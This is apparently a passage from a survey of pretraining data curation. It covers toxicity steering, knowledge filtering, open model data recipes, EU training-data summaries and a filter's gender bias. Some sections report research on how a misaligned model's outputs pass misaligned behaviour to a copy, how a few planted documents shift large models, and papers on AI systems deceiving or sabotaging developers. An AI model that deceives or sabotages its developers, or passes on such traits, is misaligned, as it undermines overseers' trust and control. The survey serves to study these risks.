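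They tested this with models of a billion parameters. Each trained on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, which contain little toxic text, and some also trained on posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on a set of difficult prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting the network's internal numbers away from toxicity while it writes:

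| Method of reducing toxicity | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Training on good answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on comparisons of answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The models trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than those trained without it, but ended up less toxic with every detoxification method. Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. A model trained without 4chan text needed medium steering to get its toxicity down to 28.31, and its loss was then 2.72. The weakly steered model with 4chan text had both lower toxicity and lower loss.

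Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again with more. Li and colleagues don't suggest that this figure applies to other models. Their model was very small, at a billion parameters, and a larger network has more room to represent rare concepts separately, so it might need far less toxic text or none. The evidence for the mechanism is also weaker than the evidence for the result. Simple classifiers recognised toxic text from the network's internal numbers more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average. The slang on 4chan also makes its text easy to tell from the rest of the web, so the model may have learned a direction for 4chan as much as one for toxicity. Abuse in polite language could be harder to isolate.

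The method also depends on the steering staying in place. If a user can switch it off, releasing the model trained on 4chan text is worse than releasing the one trained without it.

### Facts and habits

Removing bad material made models safer in *Deep Ignorance*, but keeping it made them safer in Li and colleagues' experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that whether removal helps depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Specialised knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never trains on them will usually lack it. Rudeness and willingness to go along with harmful requests need no special knowledge. A model can learn them from many kinds of text, and may need to recognise them to avoid them. In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues also found that models trained on data without harmful content, and then trained to be safe, were sometimes easier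 to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

In one result that fits this explanation, Tice and colleagues found that the model trained on stories of badly behaved AI picked the misaligned action less often after post-training than the ordinary model did. They suggest that the stories may have made the behaviour easier to train away. But other ways of adding such documents left the model more misaligned after post-training, so bad examples are not reliably useful. Removing discussion of AI also reduced misaligned choices before post-training, although those choices reflect a habit more than a fact.

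Chen and colleagues propose filtering out papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive its developers or sabotage their work. A model could learn techniques from such papers, which is a reason to remove them. It could also learn what AI systems are supposedly like, which examples of AI systems behaving well might counteract. Nobody has yet separated the two effects. The same papers would be useful to a model that helps people detect deception.

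### Traits that leave no trace in the text

A model can learn a trait from documents that contain no sign of it, so a content filter can miss those documents. Alex Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

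Harmful traits passed from one model to another in the same way. The researchers had a misaligned model write numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A second model, built from the same base model and trained on the remaining numbers, gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open questions, while models trained on ordinary numbers almost never did. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so the numbers can't have contained a hidden message that any reader could decode.

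A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that teaching the first model its trait changes the weights by a small amount Δ, and that *J* describes how the output on the number task responds to each weight. The two models' outputs on that task then differ by *J*Δ. One small training step that brings the copy's output closer moves its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. The product of the two changes is

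$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\, |J\Delta|^2 \geq 0$$

The dot product of the copy's weight change and the first model's change, Δ, can't be negative, so the copy never moves away from the first model's change, whatever the task. If Δ is (1, 1) and the gradient of the output, *J*, is (1, 2), the outputs differ by 3 and the copy's weights move by η(3, 6), where η is the learning rate. The first model changed both weights to acquire its trait, and the copy moved both in the same direction by imitating numbers. If the models had started from different weights, the same change could have quite a different effect in each.

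Developers often have one model write or rewrite training text for another, which may pass on traits the developers never tested for. The risk is greatest when both models are versions of the same base model. A developer can reduce it by recording which model wrote each document and having a model with a different base write the text, but not by reading the documents more carefully.

In other experiments, a small number of planted documents affected the behaviour of even large models, so a filter with a very low error rate can still miss enough documents to affect a model.

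### Ignorance or informed restraint

A person with broad knowledge inevitably knows some dangerous things. Doctors know which drugs are lethal in combination, and society relies on their training, their character and the law to prevent misuse. A developer could similarly leave dangerous knowledge in a general system's training data and teach the system when to withhold it.

Keeping a model from learning a fact has one clear advantage over training it to withhold that fact, because no request can extract what the model never learned. This matters most for models with freely downloadable weights, because the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards added in post-training.

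Filtering has the disadvantage of narrowing the training data. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* each removed more than 8 percent of a dataset to keep out a single subject. If the two sets of documents didn't overlap, removing both would take out nearly 18 percent, and there are many other subjects that someone could misuse. A more precise classifier would keep more text, but dangerous and useful knowledge often appear on the same page, and a model needs the same biology to explain how a disease spreads and how a vaccine stops it. If large models can learn from almost any text, as the scaling studies suggest, removing whole subjects may also reduce their abilities more than benchmarks show.

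How long a filtered model stays ignorant of the removed content depends on how it learns. A model that has to do what people do will probably be able to search the web, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could already use a relevant text when given one. A system that learns new skills as quickly as a person would need even less help to learn what was removed. Filtering is therefore weakest for systems that meet the stricter definition of human-level intelligence, unless the developer also controls what they can read after training.

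A developer could also use both approaches and give different users different access. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one model on filtered data and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. Either arrangement would keep the knowledge available for medicine and research, but the developer would have to decide whom to trust and still train the fuller version to use it with restraint.

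Training data meant to teach habits such as honesty or concern for others can hardly leave out lies, cruelty and manipulation, because a system with human breadth has to recognise them to understand a novel or advise someone who has been cheated. The experiments so far support keeping such material and adding many examples of good conduct, but the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and mostly answered short questions.

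## What developers report about the data behind deployed systems

Developers of full-scale systems have to choose the sources, filters and order of their data together, usually for one very expensive training run. Their technical reports describe these choices but rarely show whether others would have worked better.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's further training of an existing model on a planned 100 billion tokens, with a tenth set aside for Indian languages. Larger shares had given better results in tests with a related model, but the gains shrank with each increase. NVIDIA called its 10 percent share "a practical allocation".

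Published recipes can also fail to transfer. The developers of Mellum2, a coding model, added Olmo 3's mix of long documents to their own data and changed nothing else. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), scores on RULER, a test of how well a model uses long texts, fell by 2 to 3 points. The mixtures the developers tried had very similar scores overall, so a successful recipe may be one of many that would have worked about as well.

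### Six open recipes

The best-documented recipes come from developers who let anyone download their models. Besides *Olmo 3*, examples include NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and two reports from the Chinese company DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) come from smaller developers.

| Report | Training tokens | Sources | Filtering | Text written by models | Late-stage data |
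|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 5.93 trillion | 76% web, 14% science PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematics, papers and encyclopedias | Rules, deduplication, topic and quality classifiers | None listed in the main mix; about 58% of the next 100 billion tokens | Mathematics, code, questions and the best web text, then long documents |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Web text (49% of the first phase), code, mathematics, PDFs, law, 11 languages besides English | Quality levels for web text and PDFs | Rewritten web pages, questions, legal exercises | Higher-quality mix for the last quarter, then 33 billion tokens with long texts |
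| *DeepSeek-V4* | 32 or 33 trillion, depending on the model | Web, code, mathematics, long documents; no proportions | Removes mass-produced and templated pages | No share given | Records of AI agents at work |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 45 trillion | Seven parts text to one part text with images | Removes low-value model-written text and poor machine translations | No share given | Texts of up to a million tokens, after 34 trillion tokens |
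| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 17 trillion | Web, code, science, several languages | An outside firm, DatologyAI, curated everything | Over 8 trillion tokens, made for a 20-trillion-token mix | Separate mixes for the last two of three phases |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | About 70% from NVIDIA's public datasets | In-house processing for most of the rest | Included; no share given | More science, mathematics, code and reasoning |

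None of these developers reports training on an unfiltered pool. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed 84.6 percent of them, and deduplication removed three quarters of the rest, leaving 9.7 billion, or under 4 percent of the original. The final mix drew on about a third of those.

This is consistent with Mohri and colleagues, who expect the whole unfiltered web pool to outperform filtered data only at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10²⁵ FLOPs, a hundred thousand times less.

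Developers also decide how often to repeat the documents they keep. Olmo 3's team sorted its web text into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each, much as Marin's team used quality bands. It then repeated the better documents more often, up to seven copies. In an example from *Olmo 3*, the top 5 percent of a topic appears seven times and the bottom 40 percent is left out. The team had found that when good text was scarce, this worked better than using the top quarter once.

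Developers seem to agree most about late-stage data, but they differ on when to introduce it. NVIDIA switched to its higher-quality mix after 94 percent of training in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and after about 75 percent in the larger Ultra model half a year later. Nano's learning rate had already been falling for some time before the switch, while Ultra's started to fall at the switch. Ultra's timing is closer to what worked best in the small-model experiments, though NVIDIA didn't keep the rate high for most of the final stage.

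### Models that write and grade pretraining text

Several developers report using models to generate very large amounts of pretraining data for deployed systems. DatologyAI generated 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee, about 6.5 trillion of which are rewritten web pages. If all 8 trillion went into the 20-trillion-token pretraining mix, they made up at least 40 percent of it.

NVIDIA used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to create training data for Nano. Qwen3 rewrote web pages of medium-high quality in five ways, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English and converted NVIDIA's Python code into C++. The converted code improved Nano's ability to write C++, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

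DeepSeek, by contrast, deletes much of the model-written text it finds. For V4, it removed mass-produced web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls low-value generated text "implicit duplication", because it mostly rewords existing information and may do harm over a long training run. The two policies apply to different kinds of text. DeepSeek is removing the output of weak models and poor translation software, while NVIDIA and DatologyAI are generating new text from source pages and with a model they chose. DeepSeek doesn't say how much synthetic text it keeps, so readers can't compare its proportion with theirs.

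NVIDIA also wrote questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks, without using the test portions. In a test with an existing model, these questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9 percent, but raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, only from 64.8 to 66.6. In another test, new legal datasets, one of which has LegalBench in its name, raised the average on LegalBench from 64.6 to 74.7. Some of these gains may therefore come from practice with a particular kind of question, and the scores can't show how much.

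Some developers train on synthetic text released by other developers. Motif 3's training data include NVIDIA's released web collection, so Qwen3 wrote a good deal of the text the model learned from. Any mistake or habit in Qwen3's writing could reach models whose developers never used Qwen3. Ordinary factual errors can easily pass between models with different base models, unlike the hidden traits in subliminal learning.

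Developers also use models to help select data. DeepSeek used a small vision-language model to grade documents that combine text and images, and Olmo 3's team used many 30-million-parameter proxy models to help set its data mixture. Unlike in OPUS, these models are separate from the one being trained. DeepSeek says it has explored "model-in-the-loop data iteration" as a basis for future synthetic data, but gives no details.

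DeepSeek's model has a larger role in post-training, where it makes its own tasks. A task consists of a problem, a computer environment to work in and a way to check the result. DeepSeek rewards the model for making tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws. For programming, the process runs like this:

1. An agent picks a starting point in a public code repository or a past session with a user, and decides what a solution must achieve.
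2. Another agent builds the environment, writes the tests and removes anything that would give the solution away.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector looks for errors and for ways to pass without solving the problem, and a repair agent fixes what it can.

DeepSeek attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better tasks and environments, since it hardly changed the training method. This is DeepSeek's own assessment of a whole pipeline, but it is strong evidence that a leading developer considers self-made tasks worth the effort. People still chose the two standards, difficulty and correctness, and employees and partners supplied many of the original sessions.

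### What the EU summaries reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their leading models. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant to set a common minimum for these summaries.

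The template collects fairly coarse information. In *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, Maynard, who collects the published summaries, lists a size range for each type of data, such as text or images, a cut-off date, and a yes or no for each category of source. The template also has entries for the names of the provider's web crawlers and the domains they visited, but none for an exact mixture like those in the table above.

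The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries on how transparent and how useful they are. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that probably need one but don't seem to have it. The second list includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A selection of the grades:

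| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

A low grade means that the summary contains little information, not that the data are bad or that a regulator has found a violation. Good grades are possible, since several smaller European developers have earned them.

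AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes problems in the summaries available in August 2026. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which dated version, so readers can't tell which pages were included. No provider named the websites it had crawled itself. For example, AIAL found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped, although Reddit had sued it in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments.

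The wording is also often vague. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content. Google covered whole families of models with a single document, while Anthropic published separate summaries showing differences between its models. None of these documents show whether a company used a particular newspaper's articles or how strictly it filters its data. Information about filtering is the main thing that evidence from the largest systems could add to the debate over curated and unfiltered data.

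### Licences and closed sites

Site owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists public pages that crawlers should not visit, but obeying it is largely voluntary. Ai2's crawler obeys these files, identifies itself by name and doesn't bypass paywalls. It still collected 238 million PDF documents, mostly from academic sites. After filtering, the PDFs supplied 805 billion tokens, making them the second-largest source in Olmo 3's main training mix.

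As part of filtering, the team checked for private information by asking whether each document was of a type intended for the public. A conference paper could stay even if it gave a person's name and employer, but a bank statement with the same details had to be removed. The team used this test because removing every document with a name and an employer would have deleted most research papers. The check removed 4.9 percent of the documents.

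An owner can block a particular crawler only by naming it in the file. In August, AIAL found that some companies, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers in their summaries. A developer can also obtain restricted pages indirectly, through web archives. AIAL cites reporting by The Atlantic that one such archive, Common Crawl, ignored paywalls and blocks. Most of the developers in the first table rely on archives of this kind.

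Licences restrict synthetic text too, because the company behind a model can set conditions on what others do with its output. Olmo 3's developers wanted three datasets that other researchers had made by having a model rewrite mathematics pages or code. They recreated all three to get more permissive licences, using Qwen3 instead of Meta's Llama for the mathematics. They then gave an existing model a short period of extra training on each version. *Olmo 3* gives these improvements in test scores, in percentage points:

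| Original dataset | Replacement | Test | Gain from original | Gain from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwallowMath | CraneMath | MATH | 16.0 | 18.5 |
| SwallowMath | CraneMath | GSM8K | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | MegaMatt | MATH | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | MegaMatt | GSM8K | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| SwallowCode | CraneCode | HumanEval (programming) | 10.3 | 5.0 |

The mathematics replacements worked about as well as the originals. The code replacement gave only half the gain, though a longer test with 12.5 billion tokens of it gave 13.5 points. The amounts of text weren't always the same, so small differences in the table mean little. The licences seem to have meant mostly extra labour and computing time for the team.

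That conclusion doesn't extend to human writing that nobody may copy. The team could recreate these datasets because it had access to the underlying pages and code, but no amount of computing will recreate a closed newspaper archive. The amount of usable text also varies by subject. NVIDIA could build its legal datasets partly from regulations and court opinions, which governments publish, but most recent novels have owners who can refuse to let developers use them.

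Openly licensed collections help smaller developers avoid these problems. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes adapting a model to long texts with a 50-billion-token mix that Ai2 had released under an open licence. But many models then end up trained on the same sources, with the same gaps.

### The filter that removed more women than men

The fullest public account of a filter's side effects is OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022. OpenAI wanted to stop its image generator DALL·E 2 from producing graphic violence and sexual content, so it trained classifiers to find such images among hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. It began with a few hundred examples of each category and had people label more of the difficult cases.

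OpenAI set the filter strictly because it would be easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filter removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rule. To test the filter, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the full dataset and another on the filtered version.

The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but the prompt "a ceo" produced images of almost only men. The unfiltered model also produced more images of men than women for this prompt, but the imbalance was smaller. OpenAI suggested two reasons for the increase. Pictures of women on the internet may be sexualised more often than pictures of men, and the classifiers may have been biased themselves.

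A quick check of the captions showed that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. This made "woman" only about 9 percent rarer relative to "man", which seems small next to the change in the pictures of executives. Evidently, filtering can affect one kind of request much more than an overall count suggests.

OpenAI corrected the balance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It explained the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, only a third of the remaining pictures show dogs. Counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

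For real images, nobody could list every category that needed correcting. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set the weight to

$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The classifier had to be fairly weak, because one that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight and correct nothing. A weaker classifier detects only that images of this general kind have become rarer.

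With the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. The frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1 percent of their original values. Reweighting can make the remaining images count for more, but it can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the most serious material, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. This left more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. The change addressed the cause of the bias instead of compensating for it afterwards by reweighting.

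Recent accounts of filtering errors concern kinds of text more than groups of people. After it began training Nano, NVIDIA noticed that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to advertisements and everyday conversations that Qwen3 had translated into English. An additional check by a language model removed 10.6 percent of the tokens from the version NVIDIA released, and accuracy rose slightly in an internal test. The cause of the high scores isn't known, but fluent translation may make a page with little useful content look better than it is.

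Selecting data for one property can also select for another. When Mellum2's developers looked for long documents, many of the longest were records of models reasoning through problems. Training on them pushed Mellum2 towards writing in the same style, so the developers reduced the share of these records. OpenAI had made a similar correction when it increased the weight of images that its filter had made too rare.
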